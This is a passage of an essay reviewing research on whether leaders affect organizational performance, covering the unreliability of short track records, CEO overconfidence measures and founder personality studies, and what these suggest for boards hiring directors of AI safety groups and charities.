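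Healthier patients do not seem to explain the fall in deaths. Death rates did not rise at neighboring hospitals or in people's homes, as they might have if the reformed hospitals had turned away the sickest people. Changing the chief executive did not by itself reduce deaths. The reformed hospitals kept their doctors for longer, which may have helped.

In 2004, 99% of Chile's hospital chief executives were doctors. The reform raised the share of chief executives with management training by more than 35 percentage points, and most of the improvement came at hospitals whose new executives had this training. Among executives who had studied management, doctors and non-doctors did about equally well. The training may not have caused the improvement, because better managers may be more likely to study management.

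The new executives earned about 25% more than their predecessors, but there is little sign that the extra pay improved results by making them work harder. In the few cases where a hospital reappointed its existing executive under the new system, its results did not improve, and a later pay rise for doctors who ran hospitals had no discernible effect. Higher pay may still have helped by attracting better applicants, and Muñoz and Otero cannot separate its effect from that of the competition.

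The English and Chilean findings differ partly because the English study compares executives from a fairly settled pool, while the Chilean reform changed who was in the pool. If English executives were all about equally good, moving them between organizations would show no leader effect, even though a new kind of executive might do better or worse than they do. Muñoz and Otero also point out that English boards chose their own executives without strict criteria, and that only about a quarter of those executives had a postgraduate management qualification.

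This cannot be the whole explanation, because Muñoz and Otero also followed executives between hospitals and did find differences. The death rate was roughly 20% lower under an executive one standard deviation better than average. Chile's executives may have varied more, or English executives may have had less chance to use their abilities before they moved on. The English result does not show that public managers make no difference.

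### A government office with countable work

Fenizia (2022), in *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, followed managers as they moved between Italian government offices that handle social security claims. A manager who was one standard deviation more talented raised an office's productivity by 10%, mostly because older workers retired when a more productive manager took over. Fenizia estimated that assigning the better managers to the largest and most productive offices would raise total output by at least 6.9%.

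In Wilson's terms, processing claims is production work, since a manager can count what each office does. The findings suggest that some people are better at getting such work done, a skill that would help a charity that distributes bed nets. They provide little evidence about whether the same people would choose the right work, because the claims arrive regardless of the manager's judgment about what the office should do. The Chilean study is a little closer to the case of an organization whose success cannot be measured, because a hospital executive has more to decide, but the hospital can still count how many of its patients died.

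### What a few years of results reveal

Even where leaders clearly matter, a short record may not reveal which ones are good. A record's reliability is the share of the variance in people's records that comes from real differences between them. It depends on how much of the yearly variance is due to leaders and on how many years the record covers. If leaders account for a share *s* of the variance in any one year and the rest is independent noise, averaging over *n* years leaves the leaders' part unchanged and divides the noise by *n*. So

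reliability = *s* / [*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*]

If *s* is 15%, a four-year record has a reliability of 0.15/(0.15 + 0.85/4), or about 0.41. If *s* is 5%, the reliability is about 0.17.

| Leaders' share of yearly variance | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 15% | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| One third | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Suppose a candidate's former company beat the average by 10 points over four years. At a reliability of 0.41, the best guess is that about 4 of those points were due to the candidate. A board that picks whichever of two candidates has the better four-year record would then choose the better leader about 72% of the time, assuming ability and luck both follow bell curves. At a reliability of 0.17, this falls to 64%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

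A board can judge a leader more reliably if it can allow for the company's circumstances. In Quigley and Graffin's multilevel model, executives account for 21.8% of the variance and 50.9% is unexplained. If a board could perfectly remove the effects of the year, industry and firm, leaders would account for 30% of the remaining variance, and a four-year record would have a reliability of about 0.63. But lasting luck makes records less reliable. When leaders account for 15% of the variance, the reliability of a four-year record falls from 0.41 to about 0.22 if half of the noise stays the same for a leader's whole tenure.

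By the same arithmetic, if leaders in the English hospital study had accounted for 15% of the variance that remained after the predictions, the score for how well results carried over between two four-year posts should have been about 0.41. For clinical results the score was −0.04, with a margin of error of about 0.2 either way. That rules out a leader effect of 15%, but only just rules out one of 5%, which would give a score of 0.17. For finances the margin is about 0.6, so even a sizable effect remains possible.

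It can take years to tell a football coach's skill from luck. Berry and Fowler simulated the National Football League as if all coaches were equally good, and in 62% of the simulations at least one coach had a first season as good as the best one on record. Real coaches clearly mattered as a group, but Berry and Fowler needed results from a coach's first five seasons before they could confidently say that any individual was better than average, and even then they could say it only of Paul Brown.

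*Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) found that average economic growth during a national leader's time in office is "largely useless" for measuring that leader's contribution. Some leaders also get harder jobs than others. Janke and colleagues cite a study by Limodio, who found that the World Bank's high-performing managers tended to work on low-performing countries, so a simple comparison of results would have made them look worse than they were.

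Employers seem to discount records less than this evidence suggests they should. *Hiring Lucky CEOs* (Amore and Schwenen, 2022) found that luck made chief executives more likely to get the top job at another company, and that the lucky ones who moved earned more there.

### Where there is no yearly figure

Leaders may matter even more in an organization that cannot measure its success, because so little corrects their choice of direction. Berry and Fowler found evidence that national leaders affect economic growth in autocracies but little evidence that they do in democracies, which fits the idea that leaders matter more when they face fewer constraints. However, they report that Easterly and Pennings found at least as much variation among democratic leaders as among autocratic ones. Keller and colleagues found that chief executives accounted for more of the variance in smaller firms, and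 many AI safety groups and charities are small.

A director can have less power than the title suggests. Miller's *Swineherds and Hogs on Ice* applied Berry and Fowler's test to the chief judges of American state supreme courts and found no evidence that their personal leadership affected how much the judges on their courts agreed. Chief judges lead colleagues who can make up their own minds, and the director of a research institute whose senior staff choose their own projects may be in a similar position. A director who decides which projects get funded has much more influence.

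So leaders of such organizations may matter as much as chief executives do, or more, but nobody can tell from records which ones are good. The reliability formula requires at least one yearly result, and these organizations have none for their missions. A board can use a substitute, such as growth in staff or income, but that adds another source of error. Suppose growth is as reliable as the four-year record above, at 0.41, and leaders' effects on growth correlate at 0.3 with their effects on the mission. Choosing the candidate with the better growth record would then pick the better leader for the mission only about 56% of the time. If the correlation were negative, because fast growth tended to spread a bad plan, this method would pick the better leader less than half the time.

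The first finalist's record of building things quickly is therefore some evidence of an ability to build quickly, but much weaker evidence that the organization would choose the right thing to build. The other finalist may have no comparable record, and the board should not take that as a sign of lesser ability.

Boards could instead look for traits that go with good results across many leaders. Muñoz and Otero linked management training to fewer deaths by pooling data from many hospitals. This avoided having to judge one executive from a few years of noisy data, but it was possible only because hospitals count deaths.

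## What does overconfidence do in the leaders of firms?

Overconfidence matters for the board's choice because a leader who overrates a plan has little reason to look for its flaws. In studies of large numbers of chief executives, firms with overconfident leaders perform slightly better on average, but the link is weak, and the usual measure of overconfidence partly reflects a company's past success. These firms also take more risks and produce more patents, but they make worse acquisitions.

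### How stock options reveal confidence

Few chief executives will take a quiz for a researcher, so most studies infer overconfidence from behavior. The best-known method uses stock options, which companies often give executives as part of their pay. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date. If the fixed price is $10 and the shares trade at $14, the executive can exercise the option, sell the share and keep $4. The option is then 40% "in the money".

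An investor with a diversified portfolio may do well to wait before exercising stock options, since the shares could rise further. Executives have more reason to exercise early, because they cannot legally sell their options or bet against the shares, and their salary already depends on the company. An executive who waits anyway seems to expect the shares to keep rising.

Malmendier and Tate (2005), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, used this idea to identify overconfident chief executives. Their Longholder measure classifies CEOs as overconfident if they keep an option into its final year when it is at least 40% in the money at the start of that year. Malmendier trusts such choices more than what executives say about their companies, which may be for show. "What the CEO does with his own money is really the telling indicator," she said in Stanford Graduate School of Business's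 *Executive Hubris Distorts Investment Decisions*.

Executives may also have good reasons to hold their options. Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2021), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, point out that waiting to exercise defers tax, that some executives have hedged the risk elsewhere, and that some boards forbid them to exercise. Others may have inside knowledge that the shares are undervalued. But this is probably not the main reason, because Malmendier and Tate found no evidence that the executives who held on earned more than they would have by investing in an index of large American companies.

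Other researchers measure overconfidence by whether the press describes an executive as confident, or by the company's published earnings forecasts. If a company forecasts earnings of $2.00 to $2.20 a share and then earns $1.90, even the bottom of its range was too optimistic. A company that forecasts a single figure rather than a range may be showing overprecision. Kaplan and colleagues found that the option measure behaves much like the optimistic forecasts and quite differently from the single-figure ones. Most of this research is therefore about leaders who expect too much success. It offers less evidence about leaders who are too sure of their first view, the kind of overconfidence that helps staff coordinate in Bolton and colleagues' model.

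### Worse mergers and looser spending

Malmendier and Tate argue that overconfident executives overrate the returns on their projects and think that outside investors charge too much for money. They therefore expect such executives to invest too much when the company has plenty of cash and to cut back when they would have to raise more. Consistent with this prediction, investment at large American firms followed cash flow more closely under overconfident chief executives.

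Malmendier and Tate's *Who makes acquisitions?* (2008) found that the odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher under an overconfident chief executive. The difference was largest for acquisitions outside the firm's existing business and for those the firm could pay for without outside finance. When overconfident executives announced a merger, their company's shares fell by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.12% for other executives. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $90 million instead of $12 million. These share price changes reflect what investors expected of each merger, not how it turned out, though investors had a reason to estimate its value carefully.

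In both studies, overconfidence did the most harm when the leader did not need to raise money from outside the company. A nonprofit can be in the same position after a large unrestricted gift. If its director overrates a plan, the money may go into new programs that a skeptical funder would have questioned. A company's board can also see from a fall in the share price, within days, that investors dislike a deal, while the board of a charity that takes over a smaller one gets no such warning.

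### More innovation, in some industries

Overconfident executives also seem to produce more new technology. Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low found in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* that, from 1993 to 2003, firms with overconfident chief executives took on riskier projects and invested more in innovation. They also obtained more patents and patent citations than other firms with the same research spending. However, the additional innovation appeared only in innovative industries, presumably because other industries offer few new ideas to pursue.

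Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest why overconfidence could improve research but harm acquisitions. Executives tend to be more cautious than their shareholders would like, and overconfidence makes them more willing to attempt difficult research. In an acquisition, it leads them to overestimate how well they can run a larger company.

Galasso and Simcoe (2010), in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, studied 627 chief executives of 290 large firms between 1980 and 1994. When an overconfident chief executive took over, the firm's patent count, weighted by how often later patents cited each patent, rose by 25 to 35%. The count showed no unusual trend before the change of leader, which makes it less likely that overconfident executives joined firms whose research was already improving. The new patents also suggest that the firms changed the direction of their research, rather than just doing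 more of the same.

Galasso and Simcoe explain this with a model of an executive's career. Suppose half of all executives are talented and nobody, including the executives themselves, knows which half. A new project succeeds 60% of the time under a talented executive and 20% of the time under an untalented one. Future pay depends on how likely the executive now seems to be talented. It will be 0.5 if the executive tries nothing new and 0.75 after a success. An executive who fails moves to another industry and earns 0.4. (The numbers are illustrative, but the structure is theirs.)

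A well-calibrated executive sees a 40% chance of success and expects pay of 0.54, so the project is worthwhile to the executive only if the effort it takes is below 0.04 in the same units. An overconfident executive who is 75% sure of being talented sees a 50% chance and expects 0.575, so will accept effort of up to 0.075, nearly twice as much.

This mechanism works only if other people can recognize success. If nobody could tell whether the project had worked, pay would stay at 0.5 either way, and neither executive would make the effort. The model therefore gives no reason to expect overconfidence to produce more innovation where outcomes can't be judged. People who run AI safety groups presumably have other motives for trying new ideas, in which case a board does not need overconfidence to motivate them.

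Galasso and Simcoe also found that overconfidence had a larger effect in more competitive industries, where, in their model, success is stronger evidence of an executive's ability. If Garfinkel is right that nonprofits face weaker competition than startups do, this gain would be smaller for them too.

### What the pooled studies show

Innovation can lose money, and a bad merger may matter little to a firm that is otherwise doing well, so several teams have used meta-analyses to estimate the overall effect of overconfidence on performance. In *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained*, Burkhard, Sirén and colleagues (2022) pooled 199 studies and found that firms with overconfident chief executives did better on average. Strategic risk-taking explained part of the link, and the results generally supported the idea that the link is stronger where executives have more freedom to act.

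Miao, Coombs and colleagues (2023) pooled 50 samples in *CEO overconfidence and firm performance* and found a correlation of 0.10 between the two. After they corrected for errors in measuring both, the correlation rose to 0.13, with a margin of error from 0.09 to 0.17. Part of this link, about 0.05, ran through entrepreneurial orientation, a firm's tendency to innovate, take risks and act before its rivals.

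A correlation of 0.10 is small. Its square is 0.01, so overconfidence and performance share 1% of their variation. If both follow bell curves, the more confident of two chief executives will have the better-performing firm about 53% of the time. The same correlation implies a larger gap in performance when researchers use a yes-or-no label that applies to few people. If 13% of executives are Longholders, their firms do about 0.3 standard deviations better than the rest. Even so, the label is weak evidence about any one candidate, because a randomly chosen Longholder's firm beats another executive's only about 58% of the time.

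The correlation also varies widely between settings. Miao and colleagues estimate that the true correlation lies between -0.07 and 0.32 in the middle 80% of cases. If these correlations follow a bell curve, the link is negative in about one setting in five. National culture explains some of the variation. In countries where people tend to be assertive, for example, the corrected correlation was 0.15, compared with 0.05 elsewhere. The link did not differ significantly between high- and low-technology industries, but that comparison used only six samples, so it is weak evidence against Hirshleifer and colleagues' finding about innovative industries.

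*Governance beyond borders* (Agarwal, Edacherian and colleagues, 2025) combined 116 results and found that the link depends heavily on the country, including how well boards work and how well the law protects shareholders. So a result from American public companies may not apply to companies elsewhere, let alone to a charity with no shareholders. The three meta-analyses probably also share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent investigations would be.

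### Does the measure pick up confidence or success?

An executive can be labelled a Longholder only if they have valuable options, and options become valuable only when the share price rises. Kaplan and colleagues note that an overconfident executive at a failing company is therefore less likely to get the label. This makes overconfidence look better for firms than it is.

Suppose half of all chief executives are overconfident, half of all firms see a large rise in their share price, and the two are unrelated. Only the overconfident executives at successful firms can become Longholders. They make up a quarter of all executives. All of them run successful firms, compared with a third of the other executives. A researcher would find a correlation of 0.58 between the Longholder label and success even though overconfidence had no effect. Looking only at results after an executive gets the label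 would reduce this error, but would not remove it if successful firms tend to stay successful.

Hill, Kern and White (2014), in *Are we overconfident in executive overconfidence research?*, compared seven indirect measures of overconfidence in the chief executives of 94 large American firms. Measures of the same trait should correlate, but only 6 of the 21 pairs did so significantly. The value of an executive's unexercised options correlated with the company's recent stock returns (0.55) and with how favorably the press wrote about the executive (0.51). This option measure is cruder than Longholder, because a rising share price directly increases the options' value. Press coverage is not an independent check, because journalists also tend to praise the heads of successful companies.

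One of the seven measures was the company's recent returns, because some researchers assume that success makes executives overconfident. They may be right, but a study that uses success to identify overconfidence cannot easily show that overconfidence leads to success. Hill and colleagues asked other scholars to judge the seven measures, and the scholars considered none sufficient.

Miao and colleagues, however, found no significant difference in results between studies that used Malmendier and Tate's option measure, adapted versions of it, or other measures, so the option measure alone is unlikely to explain the positive average. But if the other measures also reflect past success, they could all be wrong in the same direction.

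### Do overconfident leaders have more drive?

Kaplan and colleagues compared the option measure with direct assessments of executives' personalities. The consulting firm ghSMART had interviewed more than 2,600 candidates for management jobs, usually for about four hours, and graded each on characteristics such as persistence and creativity. Of these candidates, 67 became chief executives of public companies at some point, and nine of the 67 were Longholders.

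The Longholders scored about 0.9 standard deviations lower on general ability, a summary of all the grades. The table shows some of the individual grades, on a scale where an A counts as 4. The last column gives the statistical significance level each difference passed. At the 5% level, for example, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the groups were the same.

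| Characteristic | Longholders | Other chief executives | Significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening skills | 3.07 | 3.51 | 1% |
| Openness to criticism | 3.13 | 3.45 | 10% |
| Analytical skills | 3.32 | 3.66 | 5% |
| Moving fast | 3.41 | 3.73 | 5% |
| Work ethic | 3.76 | 3.95 | 5% |
| Persistence | 3.74 | 3.82 | None |

The low grades for listening and openness to criticism suggest that these leaders were less skeptical of themselves, as one would expect. More surprisingly, they also had lower grades for speed and work ethic and no higher grade for persistence, three traits close to what a board would mean by drive. Executives whose companies made overoptimistic forecasts also scored lower on persistence and being proactive, though they were about as open to criticism as other executives.

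With only nine Longholders, a few unusual people could account for much of this. Kaplan and colleagues also compared the two groups on 28 characteristics, and about three of those comparisons would be expected to reach the 10% level by chance even if the groups were identical. The result for openness to criticism is among the weaker ones. The grades for different characteristics also tend to rise and fall together, so the 28 results are not independent.

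The link with lower ability has at least two possible explanations. Less able executives may fail to work out when to exercise their options, in which case Longholder partly measures poor financial judgment. Or they may be more overconfident because they lack the skill to notice their own mistakes, which psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. Kaplan and colleagues found that Longholders' investments followed cash flow more closely even after accounting for ability, which suggests that the measure captures something besides low ability.

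Despite the lower grades, company results were not visibly worse. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the benefits of overconfidence may have offset the lower ability, or that the measure's bias toward successful firms may have hidden the harm. They checked whether the other executives had ever held options valuable enough to qualify, and on average they had. This makes it less likely that the bias fully explains the result, but nine people are too few to settle the question.

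The main lesson for the board is that overconfidence and drive are different traits. It does not have to accept an inflated view of the plan to get a director who works hard and acts quickly. It also should not assume that the finalist who wants to double the staff is overconfident, since there may be a good reason to do so.

### Failed firms and other people's losses

Survivorship bias may also make overconfident leaders look better than they are. Galasso and Simcoe used data only on firms that had appeared at least four times on *Forbes* magazine's list of the largest American companies. They compared the same firms under different leaders, which removes some differences between firms, but the sample left out overconfident leaders whose companies never grew large or soon disappeared.

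Suppose a hundred bold leaders and a hundred cautious ones each run a firm worth $100 million. Half of the bold leaders' firms double in value and the other half become worthless, while every cautious leader's firm grows to $110 million. The bold leaders' firms are now worth $100 million on average, less than the cautious leaders' firms. But someone who studied only the surviving firms would find that those with bold leaders were worth $200 million each, and might recommend boldness to everyone. The real studies are unlikely to be this misleading, but if risk-taking makes firms more likely to fail, that would bias their results in the same direction.

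Even a complete record of profits would leave out some of the harm that a leader's overconfidence can do. Galasso and Simcoe suggest that overconfidence can benefit shareholders because they bear risk more easily than chief executives do. Unlike investors, the public cannot limit or spread its losses if an AI company releases a dangerous model, for the reason Cleo gave about AI safety founders. A company's profits may rise while it creates that danger, and its leader's overconfidence would then count as a success in the correlation of 0.10.

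### What carries over when profit is not the goal

Overconfidence probably has similar effects on behavior in any organization. A director who overestimates the chance of success will start more projects, take more risks and expand sooner. Burkhard and colleagues' results on executive discretion suggest that these effects may even be stronger in a small nonprofit whose director has much freedom. But the evidence that this behavior helps an organization comes from firms, and most of the reasons it helps them depend on visible results.

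A firm can try ten new products, drop the eight that nobody buys and expand the other two. An executive who overestimates each product's chances then does little harm and gets more experiments started. An AI governance institute that launches ten campaigns may keep all of them, or drop the ones that attract the fewest donations, because it has no way to identify the failures. Starting more projects is not worth much by itself to such an organization.

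The innovation findings apply best to research groups that can test their ideas quickly. If a safety researcher can find out in three weeks whether a new method detects deception in a model, a director who overrates the method's chances may do some good by getting people to try it. But the same director could do harm by deciding that detecting deception is the most important problem and refusing to reconsider. Patent citations measure influence on other inventors, so they cannot show whether the work made anyone safer.

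The findings about the harm from overconfidence carry over more easily, because they do not depend on observing whether the mission succeeds. A charity's leader can just as easily have ready money, want a bigger organization and be reluctant to listen. The board also cannot rely on experience to correct overconfidence. According to the NBER's *Behavioral Corporate Finance*, a research summary, selection, learning and market discipline do not keep biases such as overconfidence out of corporate decisions. A charity has little learning or market discipline, and its board may find overconfident candidates as appealing as companies do.

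A bolder director may still be useful where caution is the main problem. Some directors avoid good projects because a visible failure would embarrass them or upset a donor, much as executives avoid risky research to protect their careers. Overconfidence could offset that fear, but so could a board's promise not to punish sensible attempts that fail. Unlike overconfidence, the promise would not distort the director's judgment of the odds.

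## Which traits go with success in founders and chief executives?

Overconfidence reveals little about a leader's drive, so a more direct approach is to rate leaders on both drive and openness to criticism, then see who succeeds. In the study closest to this approach, several forms of drive predicted success at established companies, but openness to criticism did not. Most of those forms of drive did not predict success at young companies. Studies of technology founders have found modest links between personality and both funding and company sales, but their results partly conflict.

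### Rating chief executives on drive and openness

*Which CEO Characteristics and Abilities Matter?* (Kaplan, Klebanov and Sorensen, 2012) used 316 assessments of candidates for chief executive, based on interviews by ghSMART, the consulting firm whose grades Kaplan later used to study overconfidence. Some candidates were being considered for jobs at established companies that buyout firms were purchasing, and the rest for jobs at younger companies funded by venture capital. Slightly over half were already running the company they were assessed for.

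Interviewers asked what candidates had done at each stage of life, starting in childhood, and graded them on 30 characteristics. Someone who never gave up got a high grade for persistence, and someone who often asked for feedback, took it calmly and used it to improve got a high grade for openness to criticism. Candidates had reason to exaggerate, but Kaplan says in Chicago Booth's *Who Gets into the C-Suite?* that people can't keep distorting the truth through four hours of questions about their entire lives.

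Openness to criticism is close to self-skepticism, though a person can welcome comments on their management style and still never question the plan. The grades for persistence, speed and initiative roughly measure what a board would mean by drive.

The grades tend to rise and fall together, so Kaplan and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions that could explain many related scores. The main dimension was general ability. The second ran from respect for others, openness to criticism, listening and teamwork at one end to speed, aggressiveness, persistence and initiative at the other.

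When Kaplan and colleagues scored execution and interpersonal skill separately, the two had a correlation of 0.10, which is some evidence that a board can find both drive and self-skepticism in one person. The true correlation may be lower, because an interviewer who grades generously will raise a candidate's scores on everything. Chicago Booth describes the two skills as negatively correlated, and the dimension above makes drive and openness look like opposites, but that dimension describes the differences that remain after the analysis has allowed for general ability. If drive and self-skepticism had a correlation of 0.10, about 13 candidates in a thousand would be in the top tenth on both, compared with three in a thousand at −0.3.

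### What predicted success

Of the 316 candidates, 224 got or kept the job. The most precise measure of their success was the investors' verdict, which Kaplan and colleagues obtained for 81 of them. Investors considered 37 successful and 30 unsuccessful, and had mixed views of the other 14. For two broader measures, the researchers added public information, such as whether the company had gone bankrupt or listed its shares.

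The table shows how much the chance of success changed, in percentage points, when a chief executive's grade was one step higher (for example, A instead of A−). It uses the investors' verdicts on 32 buyout and 49 venture executives. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Characteristic | Buyout | Venture |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | +51* | +2 |
| Initiative | +43* | +14* |
| Keeping commitments | +38* | −5 |
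| Efficiency | +21* | −2 |
| Moving fast | +13 | +8 |
| Openness to criticism | +5 | −7 |
| Flexibility | −8 | −6 |
| Teamwork | −21 | −14* |

Efficient executives also tend to show initiative, so these estimates overlap and a board cannot add them together. Kaplan and colleagues also combined the main execution grades into one score. Among buyout executives, a score one standard deviation higher went with a chance of success 13 to 36 percentage points higher, depending on how they measured success and which other factors they controlled for. The same difference in general ability went with a chance about 28 percentage points higher when investors judged success. The combined interpersonal score had no significant link with success.

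The apparently very large effects for buyouts come from a small sample of 32 people. Buyout candidates' grades for persistence averaged about 3.6 out of 4, so the estimate for persistence depends heavily on the few executives with lower grades. All of those with a B+ failed.

The sample is also too small to show whether openness to criticism helped. A grade one step higher could have raised the chance of success by up to 20 percentage points or lowered it by up to 10, because the margin of error is about 15 points either way. On the broadest measure of success, which covers 87 buyout executives, the estimated increase is 4 points, give or take about 8, compared with 19 points for persistence. Persistence therefore probably mattered more in these companies, but openness may have helped too.

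The investors who judged the executives had also ordered the assessments, so a glowing report may have influenced their later verdicts. The wider measures only partly solve the problem, because they start from the same verdicts. Promising companies may also have attracted more energetic executives. To check this, Kaplan and colleagues looked at candidates who did not get the job and found that their traits did not predict how the company did. But only 39 of the 258 companies had assessed more than one candidate, so this check could easily have missed a real pattern.

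Kaplan and colleagues read their results as support for Bolton and colleagues' model, in which resolute, somewhat overconfident leaders do better. Kaplan and colleagues' later study of overconfidence makes that reading doubtful. Executives who held their stock options too long, a sign of overconfidence, were graded lower on being organized and keeping commitments. Both traits had predicted success in buyouts, so the executives who succeeded may simply have been good at getting things done.

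### Who had chosen the goal?

Decressin, Kaplan and Sorensen (2024), in the larger study of these assessments, *Have CEOs Changed?*, analyzed 4,939 assessments from 2000 to 2019, including 1,299 of candidates for chief executive. They found the same contrast between execution and interpersonal skill. They also found that chief executives hired from 2009 onward were no more interpersonal overall than those hired earlier, although their grades for openness to criticism were higher. They studied trends and hiring but did not compare the grades with later performance, so the evidence linking execution to success still comes from the 2012 study.

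In the newer study, however, most assessments list five to ten objectives the company had for the executive, and a common one is to raise revenue from one stated figure to another within a set number of years. The owners had chosen a goal and could check progress toward it. In this respect the job resembles running the mask factory in the reply to Garfinkel, where someone else has already decided what the world needs.

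That limits how far the finding about persistence applies to organizations whose success cannot be measured. If a buyout executive persists with a failing plan, the company misses its revenue target and the owners can step in, but the director of a policy institute could do the same for ten years and seem admirably committed. Under ghSMART's guidelines, people with "a track record of giving up" received low grades for persistence, and that description might fit a charity director who had rightly closed two programs.

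Knowledge at Wharton quotes a ghSMART author as saying that decisiveness goes with performance, but that chief executives stand out more often for deciding fast than for deciding well. Speed may likewise be worth some mistakes when a company soon finds out which decisions were wrong. Tuck School of Business reports that Sorensen advises boards to care less about how likable candidates are and more about whether they can deliver. An organization that cannot measure its success also has to ask whether candidates would choose the right things to do.

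### Young companies are different

In venture-backed companies, neither general ability nor the combined execution score predicted success. Executives with higher interpersonal scores generally did worse. Initiative was the main form of drive that was still associated with success. A smaller sample doesn't explain the difference from buyout companies, because there were more venture executives than buyout executives.

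One explanation is that young companies' results vary so much that luck hides the effect of the person in charge. Kaplan and colleagues also suggest that a young company's success depends heavily on the right business model, and so less on its manager. This would fit Garfinkel's argument, since skill at carrying out a plan matters less when the plan is in doubt.

But the venture results don't favor self-skeptical executives either. The estimate for openness to criticism was slightly negative, although chance could explain that. Executives with higher grades for keeping commitments did significantly worse on the two wider measures of success, perhaps because the head of a small company has to drop some tasks to deal with others. Flexible executives did no better, though, which weakens that explanation.

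Young and established companies also seem to draw on different kinds of candidates. Buyout candidates had higher average grades for persistence, listening and openness to criticism, while venture candidates had higher average grades for brainpower and strategic vision. Starting an organization may well call for different traits than running one, but these grades are only indirect evidence about founders, because many venture-backed chief executives are hired managers.

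### The personality of technology founders

Research on founders mostly uses the Big Five, which *Resilient entrepreneurs?* calls the most widely used measure of personality traits. The five are:

- **Openness to experience:** interest in novelty, variety and creative work
- **Conscientiousness:** diligence, planning and attention to detail
- **Extraversion:** sociability and enjoyment of company
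- **Agreeableness:** a preference for cooperation over conflict
- **Neuroticism:** a tendency toward anxiety, low mood and mood swings

None of these traits is the same as self-skepticism. An anxious founder may worry constantly about failing without examining the plan, and an open founder may love new ideas but still favor their own.

McCarthy, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of founder personalities on startup success*, studied 21,187 startups. They used commercial software to infer founders' personalities from the words in their Twitter posts. A startup counted as successful if it bought another company, was bought by one, or listed its shares. About 16% met this standard.

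Successful entrepreneurs, defined as founders whose companies had raised more than $100,000, were more adventurous, less modest and more active than employees in occupations that produce very few founders, such as cashiers and detectives. Because this compares funded founders with people who rarely start companies, it is weak evidence that immodest founders do better than modest ones.

McCarthy and colleagues also compared successful startups with unsuccessful ones, using the highest score in each founding team. Successful teams had higher scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. Team size explains part of this difference, because the highest of three scores tends to exceed a single score, and startups with three or more founders were over twice as likely to succeed as those with one.

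The researchers then sorted founders into six personality types and controlled for factors such as location and industry. Founding teams with any of three combinations of types were more than twice as likely to succeed as others. One of these combinations included an "Operator", the type that scored highest on orderliness and humility. A modest founder may therefore do well with the right partners, although testing many combinations will produce some strong results by chance.

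Founders' posts may also reflect how their companies are doing. A founder who has just sold a startup for $50 million probably writes more cheerfully than one who has just laid off the staff. Brandon Freiberg and Sandra Matz reduced this problem in their 2023 study of about 10,500 founders. According to Columbia Business School, they used only tweets from the two years before each startup began. They inferred personality with a model trained on 65,598 Facebook users who had taken personality tests.

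Founders who scored one standard deviation higher in conscientiousness raised about $170,000 more in their first funding round but were 15% less likely to sell the company or list its shares. Founders who scored higher in neuroticism by the same amount raised about $90,000 less and were 16% less likely to sell or list. The same difference in openness or agreeableness went with a 5% higher chance of raising a first round, but not with later success. Extraversion had no significant link with any outcome. These effects are fairly small. If a typical startup had a 20% chance of a sale or listing, for example, a 15% reduction would bring it to 17%.

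The result for conscientiousness seems to match the poor record of commitment-keeping executives in venture-backed companies. But Freiberg and Matz looked at sales and listings only among startups that had already raised money, which can create a false link between a trait and success. Suppose half of all founders are organized, half have a strong product, the two are unrelated, and only strong products lead to a sale of the company. If investors back anyone with at least one of these advantages, every disorganized founder they back will have a strong product, but only half of the organized ones will. The disorganized founders they back will then sell their companies more often, even though being disorganized didn't help them.

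The two studies reach different conclusions about whether conscientiousness and extraversion go with a successful sale or listing, though both used Twitter and the startup directory Crunchbase. Differences in method may explain this. Both studies also measure the personality that founders show in public, where customers and investors may be reading. Random errors in such measures usually make real links look weaker, but a founder's habit of sounding confident for investors could create links that have little to do with character.

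### What newer studies add

*Development and validation of a domain-specific scale of founder characteristics* (Danilovska, Klados and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger differences. The researchers gave 10,007 people a questionnaire measuring six traits, including "relentless resilience", "courageous decision-making" and "intrinsic curiosity". Successful founders scored 0.83 to 1.77 standard deviations higher than corporate managers and aspiring entrepreneurs. If scores follow a bell curve, the average successful founder scored higher than 80 to 96% of the comparison group. By contrast, Danilovska and colleagues cite research in which the Big Five explain only about 10 to 15% of the differences in entrepreneurs' performance.

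But Danilovska and colleagues left out founders who had not met benchmarks such as raising over $1 million, because those founders might still succeed later. Their study therefore can't show whether successful founders are more relentless than those who fail. The questions also drew on the autobiographies of very successful founders, which adds to the survivorship bias. Age may also matter, since 55% of the aspiring entrepreneurs were under 30, compared with about 5% of the successful founders. Danilovska and colleagues say that researchers still need to follow founders over time to find out whether the scale predicts success.

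Leaving out failed firms can make risk tolerance look more helpful than it is. *Personality Traits of Entrepreneurs and the Size of their Firms* (Kardaslar, Kritikos and Menkhoff) found that German entrepreneurs who tolerate more risk run larger firms. It also cites earlier research linking risk tolerance to a higher chance that the firm closes or the owner leaves it. A survey of existing firms misses many of those owners. *Personality Traits of Entrepreneurs* (Kerr, Kerr and Xu) reviewed research on who starts a business, how well it does and who gives it up, and found many disagreements.

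### Founders of nonprofits

There seems to be no comparable study of nonprofit founders. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that future research study government and nongovernmental organizations, and Danilovska and colleagues excluded businesses that were not meant to grow. Starting a safety research group takes some of the same work as starting a company, such as persuading people to fund and join something that does not yet exist, and drive probably helps with that.

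The startup studies also suggest that traits that help an organization raise money may not help it succeed later. In Freiberg and Matz's data, conscientious founders raised more money at first but were less likely to sell their companies or take them public. Investors eventually see both results, but a nonprofit's donors may only ever see how much money it raised. Columbia Business School notes that investors' preferences help determine which personalities succeed, and donors' preferences may do the same for nonprofits.

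## Do humble leaders run better organizations?

Few studies of founders and chief executives measure anything close to self-doubt. The large body of research on humble leadership comes closer. People who work for humble leaders trust them more and like their jobs better, and their teams tend to perform better. Researchers disagree about whether whole organizations do better. A leader who seems humble to colleagues may also still never question the organization's plan.

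### What the humility scale measures

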